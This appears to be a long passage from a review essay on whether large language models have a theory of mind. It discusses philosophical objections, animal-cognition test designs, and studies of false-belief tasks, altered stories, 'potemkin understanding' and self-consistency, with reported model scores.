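The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out a model of writers. A historian who reads old letters faces the same limit and can still understand a good deal about the people who wrote them. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model usually has that. The theorem limits how often a system can identify what a particular speaker had in mind, but it doesn't directly limit what the system can learn about how beliefs and desires generally lead to words. Still, people leave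 many of their thoughts out of what they write and misreport some of the thoughts they include. A network might therefore learn a good model of what people say about their reasons and a poor one of why they act. Andreas acknowledges a related problem with his three-stage picture, which leaves out emotions, as well as text that people or machines produced without intending to communicate.

The remaining objection is that accurate prediction doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Dennett's imagined Martians predict everything people do without attributing beliefs to them, and Block's look-up machine converses sensibly by retrieving stored replies. Good forecasts therefore don't show that a network models minds. A simple training objective doesn't rule it out either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are also predictors on one level, since their brains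 predict what their senses will register next. That is compatible with their having a theory of mind.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

Animal researchers have struggled with this problem for decades. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, found that the twenty years since Premack and Woodruff's paper had brought no substantial progress in showing that apes have concepts such as "want" and "know". Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, explain why better controls might not help. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to go for hidden food if a dominant one hadn't watched the experimenter hide it. She may have reasoned that he didn't know where the food was, but she could also have followed a rule about behaviour, such as that dominant animals go after food they were facing when it appeared. Any inference about what another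 animal has seen must start from something observable, such as which way it was facing, and a rule could link that directly to what the animal does next.

Povinelli and Vonk propose a test that avoids this. A chimpanzee plays with two buckets. She can see nothing with the red one over her head, but she can see through the blue one. She then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time and has to beg one of them for food. If she chooses the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on how people with buckets usually behave, because she has never seen any before. Povinelli and Vonk would conclude that she attributes seeing to that person.

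A language model can't try on a bucket, but a researcher can describe a similar obstacle to it. For example, the researcher might write that people who wear a certain kind of lens see everything except metal, then ask where a wearer will look for a metal tin that someone has moved in front of her. The description should be new, so that the model can't have read what wearers do. This is a weaker test than the chimpanzee's, because the model may have learned a general rule from text about people who fail to notice a change. If that rule worked for every way of failing to notice, and the model combined it correctly with what the person wanted, a theory-theorist would have little reason to deny that the model grasped the concept of belief. Someone who thinks that modelling a mind means imagining its experience would still have reason to deny it.

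A stronger test would look at many predictions together. Suppose Ann could find out in five ways that the tea has moved, including seeing it happen and reading a note. Suppose five things then depend on what she believes, such as which cupboard she opens, what she tells a guest and whether the empty shelf surprises her. A predictor that linked each source of information to each result would need 25 rules. One that represented her belief would need only ten, five leading to the belief and five leading from it. Povinelli and Vonk accept that data of this kind could in principle favour an explanation in terms of mental states, though they don't think the data on chimpanzees do.

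The two designs should learn differently. Researchers could teach a model one new way for Ann to find out, perhaps named with an invented word, by training the model only on which cupboard she then opens. The model's other four predictions should also change if it represents her belief, but not if it relies on separate rules. A similar test could change what Ann wants but not what she believes, to see whether the model combines the two correctly.

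A model's mistakes would also help show how it predicts people. A model that relies on frequencies should err towards what most people do, even when the story gives someone a reason to act differently. One that treats its own information as everyone's should overestimate what people know. One that has learned the everyday theory of the mind, in which people do what they believe will get them what they want, should predict that people are more consistent than they are.

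Finally, researchers could look inside the network for a state that carries information about what Ann believes, and change it. If the network uses that state to represent her belief, the change should alter every prediction that depends on where she thinks the tea is, but not the network's representation of what she wants. If nobody could find such a state, and the predictions failed whenever the wording was unfamiliar, there would be a strong case that the network relies on shortcuts. The results might also differ between mental states. Stories often say who saw an object move but may leave readers to guess why someone bears a grudge, so a network could have a causal model of beliefs about where objects are but only rough generalisations about grudges.

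## Experiments with stories about false beliefs

Reasoning models now answer questions about the standard false-belief stories almost perfectly. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini on three versions of the Sally and Anne story. All four models correctly predicted where the character would look. Only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on questions about what one character thinks another believes.

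Small changes to such stories still cause errors. The four models handled most of the changes, but all of them failed when an object was in plain view on top of a piece of furniture instead of inside it. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, on more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds. They also found that some kinds of question were still hard for the models. The newest models in both studies date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

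### Kosinski's forty tasks

The argument about what such scores mean began in February 2023, when the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of their improving language skills. The first version of his study relied on GPT-3.5. He revised it in response to criticism, and the later version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), covers eleven models and 40 tasks.

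Half of the tasks resemble the story about Sally and Anne. The other half involve a container with the wrong label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". Someone who hasn't looked inside should expect chocolate. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. The models had probably read similar stories, but not these ones.

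Each task also includes three versions in which the character's belief is true. In the popcorn story, she has looked inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin has told her what the bag contains. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions, which made eight stories. He asked two questions about each, one about what was really in the bag and one about what the character believed. A model solved the task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly. A model that guessed between two answers each time would have had a one in 65,536 chance of solving it.

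GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those with containers and 60% of those with moved objects. According to an analysis of 178 earlier studies, six-year-olds get about the same proportion of false-belief questions right. The comparison is rough and if anything understates GPT-4's performance, because researchers don't usually require children to answer 16 questions correctly to get credit for one task.

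Older models scored much lower when the true-belief versions were added. A late version of GPT-3 (which Kosinski and his critics also call GPT-3.5) solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% once it also had to get the true-belief versions right. Much of its early success must have come from a shortcut that works only when the character is mistaken, such as repeating the label. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, so it relied much less on such shortcuts.

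Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two types of task, and he took this as a sign that a single ability to detect false beliefs explained both. But general improvement in reading comprehension would produce the same pattern, especially in a sample that includes several models too weak to solve any of the tasks.

### The transparent bag

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied to the first version of Kosinski's study by changing details of its stories. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, gives this example:

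| | Original story | Altered story |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | Holds popcorn, but its label says "chocolate" | The same, but the plastic is transparent |
| What Sam does | Finds the bag, can't see into it, and reads the label | Finds the bag and reads the label |
| What Sam should think is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" | 99% | 95% |

GPT-3.5 also predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate when she couldn't read, when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket, although he had moved it himself.

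GPT-3.5 did better on a different question about the transparent bag. When the story described Sam as delighted with her find and the prompt asked what she loved eating, GPT-3.5 gave popcorn a probability of 58% and chocolate 36%. Ullman had at first reported the opposite result, which he traced to an accidental extra space between two sentences in his prompt. That space has nothing to do with what Sam can see, so GPT-3.5's grasp of her situation was fragile at best.

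Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but can't work out 213 × 261, we suspect that it memorised the small products rather than learned 99% of multiplication. Kosinski replied that we can learn little about how often a model fails from eight altered stories based on two of his 40 tasks. He added that a model might fail the transparent versions because it doesn't understand transparency, as children once failed an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was.

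Kosinski is right that a handful of failures can't establish a failure rate, but Ullman was mainly asking whether GPT-3.5 had a general method, and a few simple failures are good evidence that it didn't. The failures were also common. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested a larger set of stories with transparent containers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered only 18.8% correctly. The paper also gives an example in which ChatGPT solved a false-belief story and then failed the easier version in which the character's belief was true.

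Some of Ullman's other stories are less convincing. In one, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. But the story still ends with the original statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which might confuse a careful reader.

### Which step GPT-4 was missing

In a typical story from *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024), Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She is delighted, and the model must say whether she loves ice cream or jam. To answer correctly, a reader has to infer that Anna can see into the container because it is transparent, that she will look at it, that she will recognise what she sees, and that she will therefore know what is inside. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues added these steps to the stories one at a time to find out where the models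 went wrong.

| What the story adds | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| Anna looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| Anna looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| Anna looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4's score on the original version shows a strong inclination to go by the label, not just confusion. Telling it that anyone could see inside made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion about transparency, at least for GPT-4. Telling it that Anna recognised the contents solved most of the problem. The last row shows that the improvement didn't come just from making the story longer or mentioning Anna's state of mind.

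Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacked some common-sense inferences that the task requires. This is milder than Ullman's conclusion that GPT-3.5 probably had nothing like theory of mind. But GPT-4 failed to infer what Anna knew from what she saw, and most accounts of theory of mind, including theory-theory, cover that kind of inference. GPT-4 could infer what Anna liked from her knowledge and her delight, but often couldn't work out that she had the knowledge. It seems to have had an incomplete theory of mind, and not just a mistaken picture of the scene.

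### How adults do on the same tests

Ullman assumed that his alterations wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this with 757 adults in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The GPT models again did badly on the altered stories, but the adults also failed half of the alterations, perhaps because some read carelessly or recognised the plot and gave the familiar answer. Adults do have a theory of mind, so failing those stories can't show that a model has none. The stories on which adults succeeded are better evidence of whether a model has one.

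The main part of the study compared models with people on five kinds of test. Both the models and the people did almost perfectly on the ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters say things that aren't literally true. It did worse than people only on stories about faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful without realising it. In one of these stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. One of the test questions is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually replied that there wasn't enough information in the story to tell.

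Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. Evidently it could infer what Lisa knew, but didn't give a definite answer when the story left any doubt. LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta, did better than people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to answer that characters didn't know things, whatever the story. The original scores therefore understated GPT-4's ability and probably overstated LLaMA2-70B's.

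Researchers have also tested models on beliefs about beliefs. The order of a question is the number of mental states nested inside one another, so "I think that you believe that she knows" is third-order. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote new stories and questions and gave them to five models and a group of adults. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and did better than them on sixth-order questions. Such a question might ask whether Ana thinks that Ben hopes that Chloe knows that Dev believes that Ella wants Finn to suspect something.

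The sixth-order result is hard to interpret, because people rarely need to follow so many layers and soon lose track of the sentence. GPT-4's advantage may come from its skill with complicated grammar, and the study suggests that large models' linguistic abilities may support these inferences. A system could be excellent at parsing nested clauses and still fail to recognize that Anna can see the ice cream.

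### Stories selected because models fail them

In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues took a more systematic approach by generating stories that separately varied who enters and leaves a room, who tells whom what, and who moves which objects. They then searched for stories that a model gets wrong. Sahin, Webb and Frankland report in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) that accuracy on the selected stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B.

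These figures sound worse than they are, because they don't measure how often a model would fail on stories chosen at random. Suppose a model would answer 95% of 10,000 generated stories correctly. If a search picked out only the 500 it got wrong, the model would score 0% on the resulting test. So we can't compare GPT-4o's 9% with GPT-4's 75% on Kosinski's tasks.

The search shows that a model that handles the standard stories can fail on stories of this kind, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it in unusual situations. Knowing what the selected stories have in common would help explain why it fails. If most of them included a character who is told about a move instead of seeing it, for example, the model would probably have a specific weakness with testimony. It would also help to know how many of the same stories people get wrong.

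### Reasoning models on altered stories

De Haan and colleagues tested whether reasoning models still had the problems that Ullman found. They wrote a new story for seven of his eight alterations, because his originals might have been in newer models' training data, and asked two questions about each story. With reasoning turned on, Claude scored 100% on five of the alterations, including the transparent container with a misleading label. With reasoning turned off, it scored 70% on those five. GPT-5 scored 85%, and R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 90%.

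The other two alterations were much harder. One moved an object between transparent containers, and the other placed it on top of things instead of inside them. Every model scored zero on both, except GPT-5, which got half marks on the transparent containers. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The models were asked where Adu would look for the flower when he returned. Claude's summary of its reasoning described these events correctly, called the story a classic false-belief task, and wrongly concluded that he would look on the chest.

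De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the room. A person who imagines Adu walking in notices at once that the flower is in plain view, but a model would have to work this out in several steps. That would be a failure to understand the scene rather than Adu's mind. However, the same models correctly inferred that a character could see into a transparent container with a misleading label, so they can work out what is visible. It seems at least as likely that Claude recognised the plot and gave the answer that usually goes with it, since its summary didn't mention what Adu would see as he came in. The result shows a weakness worth investigating, but not how widespread it is, because there was only one story for each alteration and adults fail some alterations too.

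Another example suggests that a model can have the relevant information without using it. Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning off, Claude said that Jake would read the label and believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues see this as evidence that models already have the necessary skills and that training them to reason makes them use those skills more reliably. But the question "Why?" may also have been a hint that the answer was wrong, since Claude's reply began by agreeing that the researchers were right to question it.

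Just telling a model to reason step by step has worked less well. *ToMBench* (2024) found that such instructions almost never improved earlier models' scores and sometimes lowered them. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) test the instructions again in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, using their own altered stories.

Training a model to reason can also make it worse at recognising true beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, which used a reworded set of stories like Sally and Anne's. OpenAI's GPT-4o is an ordinary language model, while its o1-preview and o3-mini are early reasoning models. Users can adjust o3-mini's level of reasoning effort.

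| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

o1-preview would have scored perfectly on a test with only false beliefs, but its true-belief scores in the second column suggest that it treated characters as mistaken even when they weren't. More reasoning effort pushed o3-mini the same way, although the full version of o1 got somewhat better at true beliefs when it reasoned for longer. The average of the two columns rose from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 68% for o1-preview, a much smaller improvement than in the false-belief scores alone.

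### What a network can learn from word statistics

Most of these studies used a few commercial models whose size and training data are secret. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They wanted to know how much of people's performance a system could reproduce just by learning which words tend to follow which.

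They used 192 short passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or doesn't. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the old location and the new one:

log odds = ln(P(old location) / P(new location))

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the box, where the book was, and 0.2 to the basket, where it is now. The log odds are then ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A positive number means that the model gives the old location a higher probability than the new one. Trott and colleagues counted a model as sensitive to what John knows if its log odds were reliably lower when he had seen the move than when he had not. A sensitive model can still give the wrong answer. If its log odds fall from 3 to 1 when John sees the move, the old location is still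 the more probable answer, even though John knows the book is in the basket.

Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive in this sense. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, not much better than guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%. The 613 people who each completed one passage answered correctly about 82.7% of the time. Larger models did better, with accuracy rising by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The amount of training text and later training to follow instructions made no reliable difference.

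The researchers then tried to predict people's answers from the models' probabilities. For every model, adding whether John had seen the move improved the predictions, so John's knowledge affected people's answers in a way that none of the models fully captured. The models matched people better on a subtler effect. Both people and models are more inclined to attribute a false belief when the sentence begins "John thinks" than when it begins "John looks in", and the difference is similar in size. People might have learned this from language alone.

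These results set only a lower limit on what a network can learn from text, because the models were fairly small and much larger ones might close the gap with people. Even if they did, that would not show that theory of mind is "just" word statistics, since a network might match people by tracking characters' beliefs.

### Beliefs that change during a conversation

Sally's belief stays the same throughout her story. In conversation, people often change their minds, and a listener may need to remember what someone used to think in order to understand why she acted as she did. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, built a test of this, DToM-Track, from conversations in which a language model played both characters. In one, Alex assumes he can book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice.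 The test includes questions about what he believes now, what he believed earlier and when he changed his mind.

Six older models answered 63.9% of questions about the new belief correctly but only 27.7% of those about the old one. Each question had four options, so 27.7% is barely above the 25% expected by chance. The smaller Llama 3.1-8B scored 12.1% on the old beliefs, well below chance, which suggests that it often chose the new belief instead. The best model, Llama 3.3-70B, scored 71.3% on new beliefs and 40.9% on old ones.

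Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the way recent information interferes with people's memories. The conversation was in the prompt, but the models had trouble picking out the relevant part, which may have little to do with minds. A model that couldn't identify where a parcel had been before its last move would have the same problem, and a version of the test about parcels would show whether beliefs are especially hard. The study didn't test people, and language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions, so we also don't know how people would score.

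### What a correct answer shows

A model can answer correctly about Sally and her chocolate in several ways, including by remembering the story or assuming that characters are always wrong. Solving one of Kosinski's tasks shows more, because no single assumption of that kind answers all 16 questions correctly. A model that solves the task changes its answer depending on whether the character has looked, read a correct label or heard from someone else. But it may still use a separate rule for each source of information, instead of using them all to update a single representation of the character's belief.

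Training on false-belief tasks can also raise a model's score without giving it a general ability. Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, used reinforcement learning to train small models on these tasks and concluded that the models had probably overfitted to them rather than acquired an abstract theory of mind. In 2023, Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories, partly out of concern that developers could use it to train models to pass. A high score on a published test is therefore most informative when the model also does well on new stories with a different structure.

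Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach of animal behaviour researchers, who gradually build a case by testing one simpler explanation after another. They think Kosinski's controls were a good start but want researchers to test other explanations, such as associative learning. Experiments with altered stories have already tested some simpler explanations, and showed that early models relied heavily on labels and familiar plots.

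Ullman also argued that we could reasonably doubt that a model has theory of mind even if it passed every such test. We don't judge minds by answers alone, he says, and we know that a language model has seen far more text than any child and probably works differently. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which he wrote with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa, accepts that models can succeed on tests designed for people. His earlier argument is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a model than from a child. But if a model's correct answers could never be evidence of theory of mind, its failures on altered stories could only be weak evidence against it, and the dispute would have to be about how the model arrives at its answers.

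## Tests of whether models apply a concept consistently

A teacher can find out whether a pupil understands leap years without asking about every year. Pupils who get the rule wrong usually do so in one of a few ways. Some think every fourth year is a leap year. Others have learned that century years are exceptions, but not that 2000 was still a leap year. Two questions are enough to catch both mistakes. Most exams can be short because examiners know how people tend to misunderstand the subject.

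Researchers test language models on many exams written for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a high mark is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person. A model might misunderstand a subject in ways that no person would, and the exams weren't designed to catch those mistakes.

### Keystones and potemkins

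Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting examples. They start with X, the set of all strings of text that are relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might have, including f* and the common mistakes. A keystone is a minimal set of strings, S, that meets this condition:

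If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

So a person who gets every keystone question right must have the correct interpretation.

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. Suppose people make only the two mistakes described above.

| Interpretation | Was 1900 a leap year? | Was 2000? | Will 2300 be? |
|---|---|---|---|
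| Correct rule | No | Yes | No |
| Every fourth year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every fourth year except century years | No | No | No |
| A language model, perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |

The questions of whether 1900 and 2000 were leap years form a keystone because together they catch two different mistakes. A pupil who rules out every century year gets 2000 wrong, and one who counts every fourth year gets 1900 wrong. But explanations of the rule often use those two years as examples, so a model could get both right and still be wrong about 2300.

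Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside. A model has it if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone but f ≠ f*. If F_l is the set of interpretations that language models might have, a keystone is a valid test of models when F_l = F_h. (It would be enough for F_l to contain nothing outside F_h.)

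The definition leaves no room for slips, because one wrong answer anywhere in X makes f different from f*. Someone who understands leap years well might still get one wrong in a list of five hundred. The definition also assumes that every question has a correct answer, which may not be true of a concept like "green".

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkin understanding by testing whether models could use concepts they had correctly defined. The concepts were 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to use them.

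| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Write an example that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 0.40 | 40% |

These figures include only concepts that the model had defined correctly. Guessing would get half of the classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled that task's error rate so that 1 would match guessing. DeepSeek-R1 did little better than the others at classifying and generating, and worse than most at editing.

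In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. It is hard to imagine a person giving those three answers in a row.

Other failures may be more ordinary. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one in iambic pentameter. For the psychological biases, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one post, a young man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone, and the models had to decide whether he shows naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives. Three psychologists labelled each post and the majority view counted as correct, so a psychologist who disagreed with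 the other two would also have been marked wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people or report how often people make mistakes on them. They say, with examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. But the potemkin rate measures how many mistakes a model makes, while their framework is about which mistakes it makes. A student who defined naive cynicism correctly and then misjudged a quarter of the Reddit posts would have a high potemkin rate without having misunderstood the concept in an inhuman way.

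The researchers tested one objection, that a definition alone is too easy a keystone. A teacher might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. So they took concepts that a model had defined correctly and for which it had also classified several examples correctly, and tested it on ten more. Performance was only modestly better with this added requirement. This suggests that for these models, a few correct uses were not a reliable sign of many more.

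### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that keeps misclassifying slant rhymes might have a stable but mistaken idea of them, or no stable idea at all. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. On a scale where 0 means a model's answers were always consistent and 1 means they were no more consistent than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models were much more consistent, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03.

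The researchers conclude that models' misunderstandings come partly from conflicting ideas of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself and still disagreed with the researchers' labels about as often as the other models. It may have applied its own version of each concept fairly consistently. If so, its errors were more like those of the pupil with the mistaken rule about leap years.

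Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, turned this check into a set of 12 tests and ran them on ten newer or comparable models, using 491 concepts. In every test, a model produces something with a certain property and then judges its own work:

- It rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to answer the new question.
- It gives a correct answer with faulty reasoning, then judges whether the reasoning is faulty.
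- It gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid.

Because some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, Mancoridis and Hitzig adjust the scores for chance:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model whose answers were consistent 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions would score (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6. Models averaged 0.89 for recognising their own valid examples and 0.67 for recognising their own invalid ones. When a model had deliberately left out a step in its reasoning, it usually failed to identify the gap afterwards, and the average score on that test was −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

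Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on several of the six tests about examples and attributes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than a year newer, did much worse on closely related ones. GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5.1 on five of the six, though some of the differences are small enough to be noise. GPT-4o's good results are surprising because it was the least consistent model in the earlier study. A model's consistency evidently depends a lot on which concepts and questions the researchers choose.

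A tendency to say yes could also explain some of the scores. In all four tests about reasoning, the consistent reply to the final question is "yes", so a model that approved every description of its own work would get full marks on them. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

Even real consistency doesn't imply understanding, because a pupil who wrongly counts every fourth year as a leap year will always agree with himself. Mancoridis and Hitzig found something similar in medicine, using a collection of mistakes that language models had made in medical conversations and doctors had confirmed. Models that applied concepts more consistently were more likely to repeat these mistakes, after adjusting for how well they did on medical exam questions. The pattern held only between models, since the concepts a single model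 applied most consistently weren't the ones on which it made the most mistakes. With so few models to compare, the association might be due to some other difference between them.

### From what Mary knows to what she does

The same approach can test the concept of belief. Someone who has the concept should be able to say what Mary is unaware of and also what she will do as a result. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models can do both with 1,147 two-sentence stories, which language models had generated and human annotators had checked. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

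1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She pays for them. Was that reasonable?

The stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales, locked phones and misleading medical advice. They avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", which might signal that the question is about someone's knowledge. A reader instead has to know, for example, that a Pringles can isn't transparent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models, including several that Gu and colleagues added in a later version of the paper. Guessing would give 50%.

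| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgement of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 scores 34 points lower on the question about Mary's next action than on the one about awareness, and another 24 points lower on the judgement question. Progress was uneven here too, since o1 did much worse than the preview version OpenAI had released three months earlier.

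The scores on the third question are hard to interpret. Most are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models were strongly inclined to call Mary's choice unreasonable. Perhaps they took the question to be whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea, all things considered. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three of the models, and accuracy never rose above 30%. But asking whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, for example, is ambiguous in the same way. The second question doesn't have this problem, because if Mary doesn't know about the mould, she has no reason to report it.

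In one case, GPT-4o correctly identified what a character knew but didn't use this when predicting his behaviour. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Asked whether the neighbour knew about the snake, GPT-4o correctly answered that he didn't. But when asked to reason step by step about what he would do, it argued that his main concern would be safety, because of the snake, and predicted that he would call animal control.

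When the prompt reminded each model of its own answer about awareness, GPT-4o's accuracy on the next action rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67% to 96.9%. A general instruction to reason step by step helped both models less. When Gu and colleagues combined the reminder with an instruction to think about what each person was aware of, GPT-4o got 93.5% of the actions and 94.7% of the judgements right. So it could work out what follows from someone's ignorance, but often didn't unless the prompt drew attention to that ignorance. On a model-based account of understanding, GPT-4o has the information but doesn't use it properly. On an ability-based account, it can apply the concept of belief in a narrower range of circumstances than its answers about awareness suggest.

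A more sceptical reading is that the model succeeds mostly because the reminder tells it which fact matters. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran the test on three small open models and found some support for this. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of the awareness questions right but only 28.9% of the actions. A reminder raised the action score to 63.2%. An answered example from a similar story raised it to 66% but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14%. If the example had taught Llama to consider what characters know, both scores should have risen, so it may just have made one kind of answer more likely.

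The size of the gap also depends on the test. Gu and colleagues had reported different scores for the same Llama model, 88.1% for awareness and 38.5% for actions, perhaps because they posed or scored the questions differently. On OpenToM, a benchmark with longer stories, Saxena and colleagues found a gap of less than nine points for all three models. That comparison is looser because the easier questions are about characters' attitudes and the harder ones are about their beliefs. Neither study tested models released after GPT-5, so we don't know how large the gap is in the best current models.

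### Fruit and films

SimpleToM tests reasoning from what someone knows to what she does. A causal model of a mind should also work in reverse, from what she does to what she believes and wants, and it should work regardless of the subject matter. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o for both, using two tasks with the same logical structure.

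| Fruit task | Film task |
|---|---|
| Jason has a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away | One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90 minutes |
| Each container holds apples, oranges or both | Each film is action, romance or both |
| He can't see inside, but has beliefs about the contents | He doesn't speak the local language, but has beliefs about the genres |
| He likes at least one of the fruits | He likes at least one of the genres |
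| He goes to one container and takes something from it | He goes to one of the films |

Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probability it gave to each action. Jason should open the box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something he likes, so he should open the box in 85% of cases. GPT-4o's predictions fitted this full rule better than simpler ones, such as always choosing the nearer container. The full rule also fitted best in the film task, though less closely.

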